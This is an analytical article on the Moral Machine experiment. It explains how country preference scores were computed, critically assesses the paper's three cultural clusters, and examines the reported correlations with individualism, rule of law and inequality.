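# Country differences in the Moral Machine experiment: the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters and their correlates

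## How the Moral Machine turned answers into country scores

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail and it cannot save everybody. A team led from the MIT Media Lab put it online on 23 June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions that roughly 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made by 20 December 2017.

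The best-known results of "The Moral Machine experiment" concern differences between countries. The paper sorts countries into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster, and finds that national preferences correlate with factors such as individualism, the rule of law and economic inequality. Both results depend on nine numbers per country, which were calculated from visitors' clicks in several steps.

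### The dilemmas

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor sees drawings of both outcomes, can press a button to read a description, and clicks on one outcome to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" This is a forced choice, with no option to treat both groups equally or toss a coin.

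Suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine makes the car swerve, saving old pedestrians who are crossing illegally rather than the car's young passengers. Nobody could tell from that one answer whether the visitor was influenced by age, legality, the choice between pedestrians and passengers, a preference for action over inaction, or none of these. The experiment therefore varies nine attributes across a very large number of dilemmas.

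| Attribute | The alternatives | Where it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans or pets | Two dilemmas per session |
| Number | More characters or fewer | Two dilemmas per session |
| Age | Younger or older | Two dilemmas per session |
| Gender | Women or men | Two dilemmas per session |
| Fitness | Fitter or larger people | Two dilemmas per session |
| Social status | Higher or lower | Two dilemmas per session |
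| Law | Crossing legally or illegally | Throughout |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians or passengers | Throughout |
| Intervention | Staying on course or swerving | Throughout |

A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them cover the six attributes that describe the characters, with two dilemmas for each attribute, and the thirteenth is entirely random. In every dilemma, the software also randomly decides which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is in the car or both are on foot, and whether there are crossing signals and whom they favour. These three features give 18 versions of every pairing of characters. In their supplementary information, Awad and colleagues count about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the random ones, so hardly anyone would see the same one twice.

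In an age dilemma, the two groups are equal in size, and each character faces an older or younger counterpart of the same sex. The example above pairs a man with an elderly man, a woman with an elderly woman, and a boy with an elderly man. In a number dilemma, the larger group contains a match for everyone in the smaller group, plus one to four extra characters. Someone who spares the smaller group is presumably either giving weight to something else, such as the signal or the car's course, or clicking carelessly.

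The social status score covers less than the site's social status category. The category ranked homeless people and criminals lowest, ordinary men and women in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women highest. For the main analysis, the researchers compared only executives with homeless people, so a country's strong preference for "sparing higher status" means a strong preference for sparing executives over homeless people.

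The site began in English only. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, bringing the total to ten.

### From clicks to a preference

To get from millions of clicks to a measure of each preference, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of a many-sided option contributes to people's choices. Its output here is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the difference in the probability of being spared between characters with an attribute and characters with its opposite, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. For age, with *t* standing for one combination of those other features and *p(t)* for the weight it receives, the formula is

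AMCE = Σₜ [P(spared | young, *t*) − P(spared | old, *t*)] × *p(t)*

Each dilemma becomes two rows of data, one per group, with a 1 if the visitor spared that group and a 0 if not. A linear regression then compares the average for young groups with the average for old ones. Random assignment puts young groups in the car, or in its path, about as often as old groups, so these other influences average out. The researchers corrected for imbalances in the design. For instance, the site showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than dilemmas with them, so they reweighted the answers.

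For the world as a whole, the age AMCE is 0.49. This is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and the older group, not the share of people who would save the young. Exactly one of the two groups survives, so the probabilities must add up to 1, and the higher one is (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of cases and the older group in 25.5%. The preference for inaction is very weak, as its AMCE of 0.06 works out at 53% against 47%. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and a negative one would mean that visitors leaned the other way.

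The 74.5% is a share of choices, so it does not show how much individual visitors differ. About three quarters of visitors might always save the young while the rest always save the old, or all visitors might lean moderately towards the young and sometimes let other considerations override age. Both patterns would give the same AMCE. Similarly, an AMCE near zero could come from visitors who ignore an attribute or from two groups whose opposite preferences cancel out.

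The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the site set against each other. In the data behind the main results, young always faced old and women always faced men. Late in the project the team added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the analysis. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the AMCEs for age, gender, fitness, status and species, because an attribute cannot affect a choice between two groups that share it, which pulls every split towards 50–50. Comparisons between countries are still valid because visitors everywhere drew from the same mix of dilemmas, but the 0.49 figure depends partly on that mix.

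The method assumes that a person's answer to a dilemma does not depend on how many dilemmas they have already seen, or on which side of the screen each outcome appears. The researchers tested this by computing the AMCEs separately for each of the thirteen positions in a session and for each side of the screen, and the results barely changed. They also compared the full data with each user's first completed session alone, because people who played many sessions count for more in the full data and everyone saw a summary of their own choices after the first session. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same. However, another check found that people who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than people who relied on the drawings. Some visitors may not have recognised the characters, in which case the published effects are a little too small.

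### From preferences to country scores

The site took each visitor's location from the IP address of their computer or phone, and the researchers treated this as the visitor's country of residence. The site never asked for nationality, so a Brazilian student answering from Berlin counts towards Germany.

The team then dropped every country with fewer than 100 respondents, a cut-off they describe as a rule of thumb, and computed nine AMCEs for each of the remaining 130. Their samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, and the smallest give much less precise estimates. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer 202 age dilemmas in total. A rough calculation gives the resulting AMCE a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.0008 for the worldwide age AMCE, even before allowing for the tendency of one person's answers to be similar. The small country's true value could easily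 be 0.1 higher or lower than the estimate.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) draws on the open dataset for a benchmark to test language models, and reports some of the country values. Japan has the weakest preference of all 130 countries for sparing more people, with an AMCE of 0.374. By the same arithmetic as before, visitors from Japan still saved the larger group in nearly 69% of cases. Guernsey, a small island in the English Channel, has the strongest preference for the young, at 0.642. (The project's own results website ranks only 117 countries and, by Ng and Kasneci's reconstruction, probably leaves Guernsey out.) All 130 countries have positive AMCEs for number, age and social status, so they all favour the many, the young and the executive, and differ only in how strongly.

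One more step separates these AMCEs from the scores that the researchers used to group countries. The nine attributes vary by very different amounts. Country AMCEs for inaction all lie between roughly 0 and 0.1, while those for sparing humans over pets run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Left as they were, the attributes with the widest spread would dominate any comparison. Awad and colleagues therefore converted each AMCE into a z-score, a country's distance from the average of all countries, in standard deviations:

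*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the country's AMCE for an attribute, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation across countries. If the average AMCE for sparing more people were 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.05 (both invented figures), Japan's z-score would be (0.374 − 0.50) / 0.05, or about −2.5.

A z-score of −2.5 on saving more people means that a country's preference for saving the many is much weaker than other countries'. On a chart, it can easily be mistaken for a strong preference for saving the few, even though every country's unstandardised score is well above zero. Standardising also magnifies small disagreements. Countries differ by a few percentage points on inaction and by far more on humans versus pets, but one standard deviation counts equally on both. The nine z-scores of a country with 101 respondents also look as reliable as those of a country with hundreds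 of thousands.

### Who answered

Participants came because they had heard of the site, not because anyone recruited them, and they often arrived in bursts when it went viral. *Inside the Moral Machine*, a post about the project, dates the biggest surge to early October 2016, when the site twice reached the front page of Reddit.

Later that month the team added an optional survey that visitors could fill in after a session. It asked about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. About 586,000 users, roughly a quarter of the total, gave their demographic details, so the make-up of the rest is unknown. Most of those who answered were men, while 27% were women and 2% chose "other". Most had been to college, and most were in their 20s or 30s. In the United States, where Awad and colleagues could compare the survey with census data, the Moral Machine's users were younger and more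 often male than the population. Countries also contributed very unequally, with the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France among the most heavily represented.

### What the scores are supposed to show

Awad and colleagues take the country scores as evidence of systematic differences that are at least partly cultural, but they do not claim to have found the cause. People in culturally similar countries tend to give similar answers, and the scores correlate with measures of culture, institutions and wealth that others had collected for different purposes.

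A reader can accept every score and still reject the cultural explanation. Countries that share borders, languages or ancestry resemble one another in many ways at once, so 130 countries are not 130 independent pieces of evidence that, say, individualism shapes moral preferences. The paper's supplement lends this objection some support, since it reports that countries whose populations are genetically closer to that of the United States also give answers closer to American ones.

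Others doubt that the answers measure national values. Visitors chose whether to take part, and Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that forced choices hide a widespread wish for cars to treat people equally. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede that the dilemmas gave users no way to state such a wish explicitly.

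## The case for three clusters of countries, and how firmly the data support them

To see whether countries fall into groups with similar preferences, Awad and colleagues clustered all 130 countries by their nine z-scores, using no information about geography, language or religion. The resulting tree put Norway on the same branch as Denmark, Japan with South Korea, and Argentina with Uruguay. The researchers divided the tree into three branches, which they named Western, Eastern and Southern.

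The regional pattern is good evidence that people in neighbouring or culturally similar countries give similar answers. It is much weaker evidence for three distinct groups, because a clustering algorithm can sort countries into three groups even when the differences between them are gradual.

### How the clustering works

Hierarchical clustering starts with every country as a group of one. The computer merges the two most similar groups and repeats this until all the countries are in one group. The sequence of mergers forms a tree.

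Awad and colleagues measured how much two countries differ by Euclidean distance. This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two dimensions to nine:

*d* = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₉ − *y*₉)²]

Here the *x*s are one country's z-scores and the *y*s are the other's. To choose which groups to merge, the researchers used Ward's method, which looks for the merger that adds least to the spread within groups. The cost of merging two groups is

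cost = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *d*²

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of countries in the groups and *d* is the distance between the groups' average scores.

Suppose there are only three countries and two attributes, with these invented z-scores:

| Country | Sparing the young | Sparing more people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | −1.4 | −1.0 |

A and B are √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 apart, B and C are 2.5 apart, and A and C are 3.0 apart. Merging two single countries increases the sum of squared distances from group averages by half the squared distance between the two countries. The increase is 0.125 for A and B, 3.125 for B and C, and 4.5 for A and C. The computer therefore merges A and B first, and their average is (0.8, 0.65). C is 2.75 from that average, so adding it would increase the sum by ⅔ × 2.75², or about 5.04. That is about forty times the increase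 from the first merger, which is a good reason to stop before adding C and report two groups.

Real data may offer no such obvious stopping point. If twenty more countries lay evenly spaced between B and C, the computer would still build a tree, and a researcher could still cut it into two, three or nine groups, but the borders would run between countries that hardly differ. Any set of 130 countries yields three clusters if the tree is cut at three branches, so the case for three has to rest on other evidence.

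### Which countries are in which cluster

The labels describe the general pattern, but each cluster has members that do not fit its name, such as those in the table. The table combines the tree in the main paper, a list of countries in Awad and colleagues' supplement, and a list in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) that sorts countries by official language and cluster.

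| Cluster | Typical members | Less expected members |
|---|---|---|
| Western | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, Germany, Sweden, Italy, Poland, Russia | Brazil, Nicaragua, Iraq, Syria, Tunisia, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Eastern | China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Iran | Armenia, North Macedonia |
| Southern | Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Peru, Chile, Venezuela | France, Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia, Turkey, Azerbaijan, Mongolia, the Philippines |

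The supplement also cuts the tree lower down, into nine smaller groups. Some of these look very sensible. One contains Switzerland, Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and all the Nordic countries, and another contains China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. Others are odder. Brazil shares a group with Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Kazakhstan, while Vietnam and Tunisia join the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. (The list prints Austria twice, and its second appearance, next to New Zealand, is presumably a slip for Australia.)

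France, which is in the Southern cluster, is the best-known exception. Awad and colleagues describe part of that cluster as countries with some French influence: France itself, its overseas territories, and places once under French rule. Morocco and Algeria fit this description. But France also ruled Tunisia and Vietnam, which are in the Western cluster, and Lebanon and Cambodia, which are in the Eastern one. France's own small group within the Southern cluster includes Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Mongolia, which France never ruled. French influence may explain some of these placements, but it looks like an after-the-fact description of the group.

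The paper also describes Latin American countries as "cleanly separated in their own sub-cluster". This is only roughly right. Brazil and Nicaragua are in the Western cluster, the Dominican Republic is in France's group, and the main Latin American group also contains Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines.

### How the clusters differ

Awad and colleagues describe each cluster by its average z-scores. The next table compares those descriptions with the approximate range of the countries' AMCEs, taken mostly from the axes of the supplement's scatter plots. The third column converts each range into how often visitors made the more popular choice.

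| Preference | Country AMCEs | Share of cases | Pattern across clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% | Much weaker in the Southern |
| More people over fewer | 0.37 to 0.6 | 69–80% | Japan and China near the bottom |
| Young over old | 0.3 to 0.64 | 65–82% | Weaker in the Eastern, stronger in the Southern |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% | Similar in all three |
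| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% | Weaker in the Eastern, stronger in the Southern |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% | Strong in the Southern |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% | Strong in the Southern |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | Similar in all three |
| Inaction over action | 0 to 0.1 | 50–55% | Stronger in the Western |

"Weaker" and "stronger" here mean relative to other countries. On average, visitors from all 130 countries favoured the young. Several news reports missed this. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reported that Eastern countries were more likely to prefer saving older people over the young. Dezeen's *MIT surveys two million people to set out ethical framework* was closer, but still wrong, in reporting that people in the East did not favour the young over the old.

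China's results show how much ranks and rescaled scores can exaggerate differences between countries. Quartz correctly reports that China ranks 115th of 117 countries for sparing the young. On the project website's scale, where the weakest preference scores 0 and the strongest scores 1, China scores 0.10, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. Ng and Kasneci compared this scale with a version that includes Guernsey and Réunion, and their figures imply approximate AMCEs of 0.35 for China and 0.50 for Mexico. Visitors from China therefore spared the younger group in roughly 67% of cases and visitors from Mexico in roughly 75%, a real difference, though both strongly favoured the young.

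Swinburne University's *The Moral Machine* (2018) makes a different mistake, crediting the Eastern cluster with a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. The original paper reports that this preference is weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, as is the preference for sparing the young. Ng and Kasneci list country scores that fit this pattern, with Mexico at 0.63, the United States at 0.52, China at 0.43 and Japan at 0.37. The mistake may come from assuming that hierarchical societies must favour executives over homeless people.

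Similar cluster averages can also hide large differences between countries in the same cluster. The three clusters give about the same weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers, but Japan ranks first of 117 countries on this preference and China 116th, according to Quartz. Both countries are in the Eastern cluster and in the same one of the nine smaller groups. China ranks 9th for sparing the lawful, while India, also in the Eastern cluster, ranks 97th. The Eastern average is therefore a poor guide to China's preference on either question.

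Standardising also affects the clusters, because z-scores give all nine attributes the same influence on the distances between countries. The weak preference for inaction, on which visitors everywhere were almost evenly split, therefore affects the clusters as much as the strong preference for humans over pets.

### Do the checks support three clusters?

The clusters could have reflected the language of the website rather than its visitors' preferences, so Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the choices that visitors made from the pictures, without opening the written descriptions. The same three clusters appeared. The supplement mentions small changes, especially among the countries with French links, which are also the hardest to explain. It adds that Spain is in a different cluster from most Spanish-speaking countries, which suggests that language does not have a strong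 effect. The check is a good test of whether the wording of the descriptions mattered, but it cannot rule out other effects of a shared language, such as which news sites sent people to the Moral Machine.

The researchers also compared Ward's method with three alternatives, for various numbers of clusters. They used two measures of how compact and well separated the resulting groups are:

- On the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, Ward's method beat the two other merging rules for fewer than 20 clusters. But k-means, a method that sorts countries into a chosen number of groups without building a tree, did better still.
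- On the silhouette index, which compares a country's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, a rule called average linkage did best for fewer than ten clusters. Ward's method did best only with larger numbers.

At three clusters, Ward's method does not rank first on either measure. There were still reasons to use it, since k-means produces no tree and average linkage often scores well by splitting off a few unusual countries and leaving most of the rest together. The bigger limitation is that Awad and colleagues used these measures to choose a method, not to argue that three clusters fit better than two or four. The comparison also does not show whether the different methods group the same countries together.

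Their most impressive check compares their groups of countries with those on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which sorts countries by culture using the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs. The map doesn't depend on Moral Machine data, so any match is informative. Because the map has nine groups (such as Protestant Europe, Latin America and the Confucian countries), the researchers tested the nine smaller groups from their tree, not the three large clusters. They left out countries the map does not classify, such as Israel and Nigeria.

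The researchers measured the match between the Moral Machine groups and the cultural groups in two ways. To calculate purity, they counted the countries in each Moral Machine group that belong to its most common cultural group, then divided the total by the number of countries. Purity was 0.589, or 63 of 107 countries. This measure allows several Moral Machine groups to share the same cultural group, so the researchers also calculated maximum matching, for which they paired each Moral Machine group with a different cultural group to get the most countries in common. Maximum matching was 0.542, or 58 countries. Both figures were far higher than those from 1,000 random assignments of countries to groups.

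The comparison with random assignment rules out the possibility that the country scores are just noise or are unrelated to culture and geography. However, it is weak evidence for distinct clusters. Even an arbitrary division of the world into nine bands of longitude would probably match the cultural map better than chance, because neighbouring countries often belong to the same cultural group. The tree would also do so if preferences changed gradually from one region to the next, with no gaps. A test of whether there are three clusters would need to compare the real data with simulated data that vary smoothly, and the paper includes no such test.

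The supplement also reduces the nine AMCEs to the two dimensions that capture most of the variation, and the three clusters occupy different parts of the resulting map. This adds little support for the clusters, because they come from the same numbers as the map, and Ward's method tends to divide points along the directions in which they are most spread out, whether or not there are gaps between them.

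The weak correlations between attributes are a reason to doubt that the gaps between the clusters are large. If countries formed three well-separated groups, any two attributes on which the groups differ would usually be correlated across countries. Yet only four of the 36 pairs of attributes have a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction. For example, the Southern cluster is high on both sparing women and sparing the fit, but the two preferences have a correlation of just 0.09. The clusters' average profiles are real, but individual countries follow them loosely. It seems safer to treat the three clusters as a convenient summary of regional tendencies than as three kinds of moral culture.

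### Noise in the smallest countries

The clustering also ignores how imprecise the smallest countries' scores are. The rough standard error of 0.06 for the age AMCE of a country with 101 respondents comes from their 202 age choices. If *p* is the share of choices that spare the younger group, the AMCE is 2*p* − 1. With *p* at the worldwide figure of 74.5%, its standard error is

2 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] = 2 × √[0.745 × 0.255 / 202] ≈ 0.06

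This assumes that all 202 choices are independent, so the true error is probably somewhat larger.

Country AMCEs for age range from a little over 0.3 to 0.64. With 130 countries and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06. The sampling error in a country with 101 respondents is therefore about as large as the typical difference between a country and the world average. Sampling error is a bigger problem for inaction. All 1,313 of the respondents' dilemmas bear on it, which lowers the standard error to about 0.03, but the standard deviation between countries is only about 0.02.

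An error of one standard deviation on each attribute would make a country's place in the tree close to arbitrary. Two countries with the same true preferences and errors of that size would, on average, look about as far apart as two countries picked at random. Jersey and Guernsey may be an example. The islands are neighbours with similar histories, but Vida and colleagues list Jersey in the Western cluster and Guernsey in the Southern. Neither has many more than 100,000 inhabitants, so their samples were presumably small, and chance is a more likely explanation than a moral divide.

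Large countries do not have this problem. With 10,000 respondents, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.006 for age, about a tenth of the standard deviation between countries. France had one of the largest samples, so sampling error does not explain its place in the Southern cluster. But small countries still affect the tree around the large ones, because Ward's method gives Guernsey as much weight as France.

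The data are public, so other researchers could test how much this matters. They could resample each country's respondents many times and count how often the country changes cluster, or repeat the analysis without countries with fewer than 1,000 respondents. Nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis. Ng and Kasneci returned to the country data in 2026, but only to check four countries' scores against the project's website, and Vida and colleagues used the three clusters without testing them.

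## Individualism, rule of law, wealth and inequality as explanations

Countries with similar answers are often neighbours, and they may have other things in common. Awad and colleagues compared the country AMCEs with national indicators, such as income per person and economic inequality, and found several correlations. They take these as a sign that the data are sound despite the self-selected sample, since meaningless clicks would be unlikely to correlate with income statistics. They also suggest an explanation for each correlation, but say they "do not attempt to pin down the ultimate reason or mechanism".

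The correlations are probably real but modest. It is hard to tell which indicator, if any, is responsible for them, because countries with strong institutions are usually also rich and individualistic.

### How large the correlations are

The number of countries varies because no indicator covers all 130.

| National indicator | Moral Machine measure | Countries | ρ | Shared variance in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
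| Individualism | Sparing more people | 87 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 87 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 122 | 0.30 | 9% |
| GDP per capita | Sparing the lawful | 110 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Income inequality (Gini) | Sparing higher status | 98 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Women's relative health and survival | Sparing women | 104 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Cultural distance from the US | Moral Machine distance from the US | 72 | 0.49 | 24% |

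The social psychologist Geert Hofstede based the individualism score largely on surveys of IBM employees around the world. A high score means people think of themselves as "I" rather than "we". The World Bank's rule of law index summarises perceptions of courts, police, property rights and crime. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all the income. The World Economic Forum's health and survival index combines the sex ratio at birth, which is used to detect "missing" girls, with women's healthy life expectancy relative to men's. Cultural distance compares countries' answers to the World Values Survey, and Moral Machine distance is the straight-line distance between two countries' nine preferences.

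All the correlations are Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a country's two ranks and *n* is the number of countries. Suppose five countries rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on inequality and 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 on sparing executives. The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4. That is almost the same as the real figure for inequality, and it leaves room for the most equal country to have the second-strongest preference for executives.

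Squaring ρ gives the share of the variance in one ranking that is associated with the other. For inequality this is 0.41², or about 17%, and the rest reflects other influences and sampling error. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, guessing that the more unequal of two randomly chosen countries favours executives more would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A similar guess about rule of law and sparing the lawful would be right about 60% of the time. Noise in the smallest countries' scores weakens all these correlations, so the true relationships may be somewhat stronger.

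In their supplement, Awad and colleagues also estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing the lawful. This looks too high. Country AMCEs for this preference span only about 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of around 4 points. A correlation of 0.3 would then imply a rise of 1 or 2 points. Even a rise of 3.4 points in the AMCE would change the share of choices that spare the lawful by less than 2 points.

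### What might explain them

Awad and colleagues reason that people in individualistic cultures give more weight to the number of lives because these cultures stress the distinctive value of each person. They explain the weaker preference for the young in collectivistic cultures by the respect those cultures say is due to older people. The explanation for age is more convincing, because the opposite result for number would have been just as easy to explain. If visitors from collectivistic countries had been keener to save the larger group, one could have said that they put the good of the group above the individual.

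The two findings also overlap. Across countries, the preferences for sparing more people and for sparing the young have a correlation of 0.65, the strongest between any two of the nine attributes. A partial correlation estimates what is left of the link between individualism and age among countries with the same preference on numbers:

(0.43 − 0.50 × 0.65) / √[(1 − 0.50²)(1 − 0.65²)] ≈ 0.16

The correlation between individualism and the preference for sparing the young is 0.16 when the preference for sparing more people is held constant, and with 87 countries chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. The equivalent figure for individualism and sparing more people, holding the age preference constant, is about 0.32. So the correlation with the age preference, though it has the better explanation, adds little to the correlation with sparing more people. These estimates are rough,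 because the three correlations behind them do not all come from the same countries or the same formula.

Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weak rule of law see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it, and so become more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. They also mention the reverse, that institutions may be weak because people are less inclined to follow rules. GDP per capita shows a similar correlation, as one would expect if good institutions make countries richer.

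The preference for sparing the lawful correlates with the rule of law across countries, yet its average strength is about the same in all three clusters. Both can be true because each cluster mixes countries with strong and weak institutions. The Western cluster includes Sweden and Iraq, the Eastern Japan and Iran, and the Southern France and Venezuela. If half the countries in every cluster had strong institutions and an AMCE of 0.36, and the other half had weak ones and an AMCE of 0.34, all three clusters would average 0.35, even though countries with stronger institutions favoured the lawful more. The clusters' average institutions do differ, but the preference changes by only 1 or 2 points per standard deviation of institutional strength, so the resulting gaps between clusters would be hard to see.

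Awad and colleagues propose two explanations for the link between inequality and sparing executives over homeless people. Living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or egalitarian norms may influence both how much inequality people in a country tolerate and how they answer. In their supplement, they also suggest that the samples may contain too many high-status people, especially in unequal countries, in which case the correlation would partly reflect who visited the site. The survey data give some reason to doubt that this fully explains the correlation, because gender and religiosity, not income, were the most notable influences on the nine preferences among the roughly 493,000 visitors in that analysis. But those visitors were volunteers too, and income is an imperfect measure of status.

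Visitors from nearly all countries favoured women over men, more strongly where women's health and survival are better. The suggested reason is that people see men as more expendable where they devalue women's lives less. The health and survival index is an imperfect measure of how much people devalue women's lives, since a country can also score well on relative life expectancy because its men die young.

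### Overlapping indicators

Each of these explanations pairs one indicator with one preference, but the indicators also correlate with other preferences. Individualism correlates with sparing humans over pets (0.47). The rule of law correlates with sparing humans (0.32), sparing more people (0.23) and a weaker preference for executives (−0.30). The last correlation is as large in magnitude as the one with sparing the lawful, the preference that the rule of law is supposed to explain. The supplement links individualism and institutions to a common source, since societies with tight kin networks tend to be less individualistic and to have weaker institutions.

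To address this, Awad and colleagues ran linear regressions with several social, political and economic measures, and report that their results hold when they control for potential confounders. This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which, for example, inequality stands in for another indicator in the model. It does less to rule out unmeasured causes. The regressions also use pairwise exclusion, which includes every country that has data for a given pair of variables, so different parts of one regression can rest on different sets of countries.

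A correlation across countries may not hold among people within them. Suppose that 80% of visitors from country A and 20% of visitors from country B are individualists. In A, individualists and collectivists both save the larger group in 78% of cases, and in B both do so in 72%. Visitors from the more individualistic country save the larger group more often, but individualists do so no more often than collectivists from the same country. Inferring a link among individuals from a link across countries is known as the ecological fallacy. The Moral Machine's survey did not measure individualism, and Hofstede's scores came from IBM employees rather than Moral Machine visitors, so the data cannot show whether the link holds among individuals.

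### Countries are not separate pieces of evidence

The usual test of a correlation treats each country as an independent observation. But societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so ten similar societies may amount to only one independent observation. Anthropologists have worried about this since the nineteenth century and call it Galton's problem.

A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If regions contain *m* countries each, the uncertainty in a correlation (its variance) grows by a factor of

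1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*₁ × *r*₂

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure, from 0 to 1, how alike countries in the same region are on the indicator and on the preference. With ten countries per region and both values at 0.5 (invented figures), the factor is 3.25, and 98 countries carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The P value for inequality and status would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.02. The links between rule of law and sparing the lawful, and between women's health and sparing women, would no longer pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Individualism and sparing more people would still pass it comfortably.

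Latin America shows most clearly why related countries should not be treated as independent evidence. It provides 18 of the 98 countries in the inequality comparison. Incomes there are very unequal, and most of its countries belong to the Southern cluster, where the preference for sparing executives is strong. Because these countries also share a history of Iberian colonial rule, Catholicism and closely related languages, they are not 18 separate confirmations that inequality shapes moral preferences. Their inequality might go back to colonial land ownership, for example, while their preference for sparing executives might come from something else they have in common.

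One region can have a large effect on a worldwide correlation. Suppose that inequality and the preference for executives are unrelated within Latin America and within the rest of the world, but that Latin American countries average two standard deviations higher on both. The ordinary correlation across all 98 countries would then be about 0.37. A gap of two standard deviations is a generous assumption, and inequality may well be related to the preference outside Latin America too. Comparing countries within regions would test this. If the more unequal countries favour executives more within Latin America, within Europe and within Asia, then a shared Latin American history cannot be the explanation. Brazil would be an interesting case because it is very unequal but its answers overall put it in the Western cluster. Awad and colleagues do not report the correlation region by region.

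They do allow for geography in their analysis of distances from the United States. Moral Machine distance has a correlation of 0.49 with cultural distance and 0.58 with genetic distance. The genetic measure uses genes that do not affect behaviour, so it indicates how recently two populations shared ancestors. The supplement then adds each country's distance from the United States in kilometres:

| Main predictor | Countries | Coefficient (standard error) | R² |
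|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance | 96 | 26.79 (10.99) | 0.063 |
| Cultural distance | 65 | 9.32 (2.61) | 0.183 |

Both coefficients are statistically significant, so Awad and colleagues conclude that proximity alone does not account for the pattern. The whole model for genetic distance explains only about 6% of the variation in Moral Machine distance (its R²). This is much less than the 34% obtained by squaring 0.58, probably in part because a straight line fits the data worse than a comparison of ranks. The cultural model explains 18%, although it covers fewer countries.

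Controlling for distance from the United States does not solve Galton's problem. The model adjusts for how far Japan and South Korea are from the United States, but not for how close they are to each other, so it still treats them as independent cases.

Culture in general could still explain the differences between countries. According to the supplement, culture passes from parents to children and between populations, so shared ancestry is one way countries come to have similar values. But the case for any particular factor, such as inequality or individualism, is weaker because related countries share so many others.

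### The dispute over the trolley dilemmas

A disagreement over other data from the same website shows that results can change when the analysis accounts for how countries are related. In June 2017 the team added a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless one person dies. In Switch, a man can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path.

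*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. Averaged across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The rates varied considerably, and the researchers linked this variation to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and replace old ones. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. The researchers argued that where friends are hard to replace, people have more reason to avoid opinions that could lose them friends.

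Relational mobility scores were available for 23 of the countries, and they correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The correlations remained after controlling for individualism, GDP and religiosity. But Asian countries accounted for most of the relationship, with correlations of 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93. Judging by the P values, the Asian figures are based on only six countries. The other countries are bunched together, with high relational mobility and high acceptance. As in the Latin American case, one region provides much of the evidence for a worldwide relationship.

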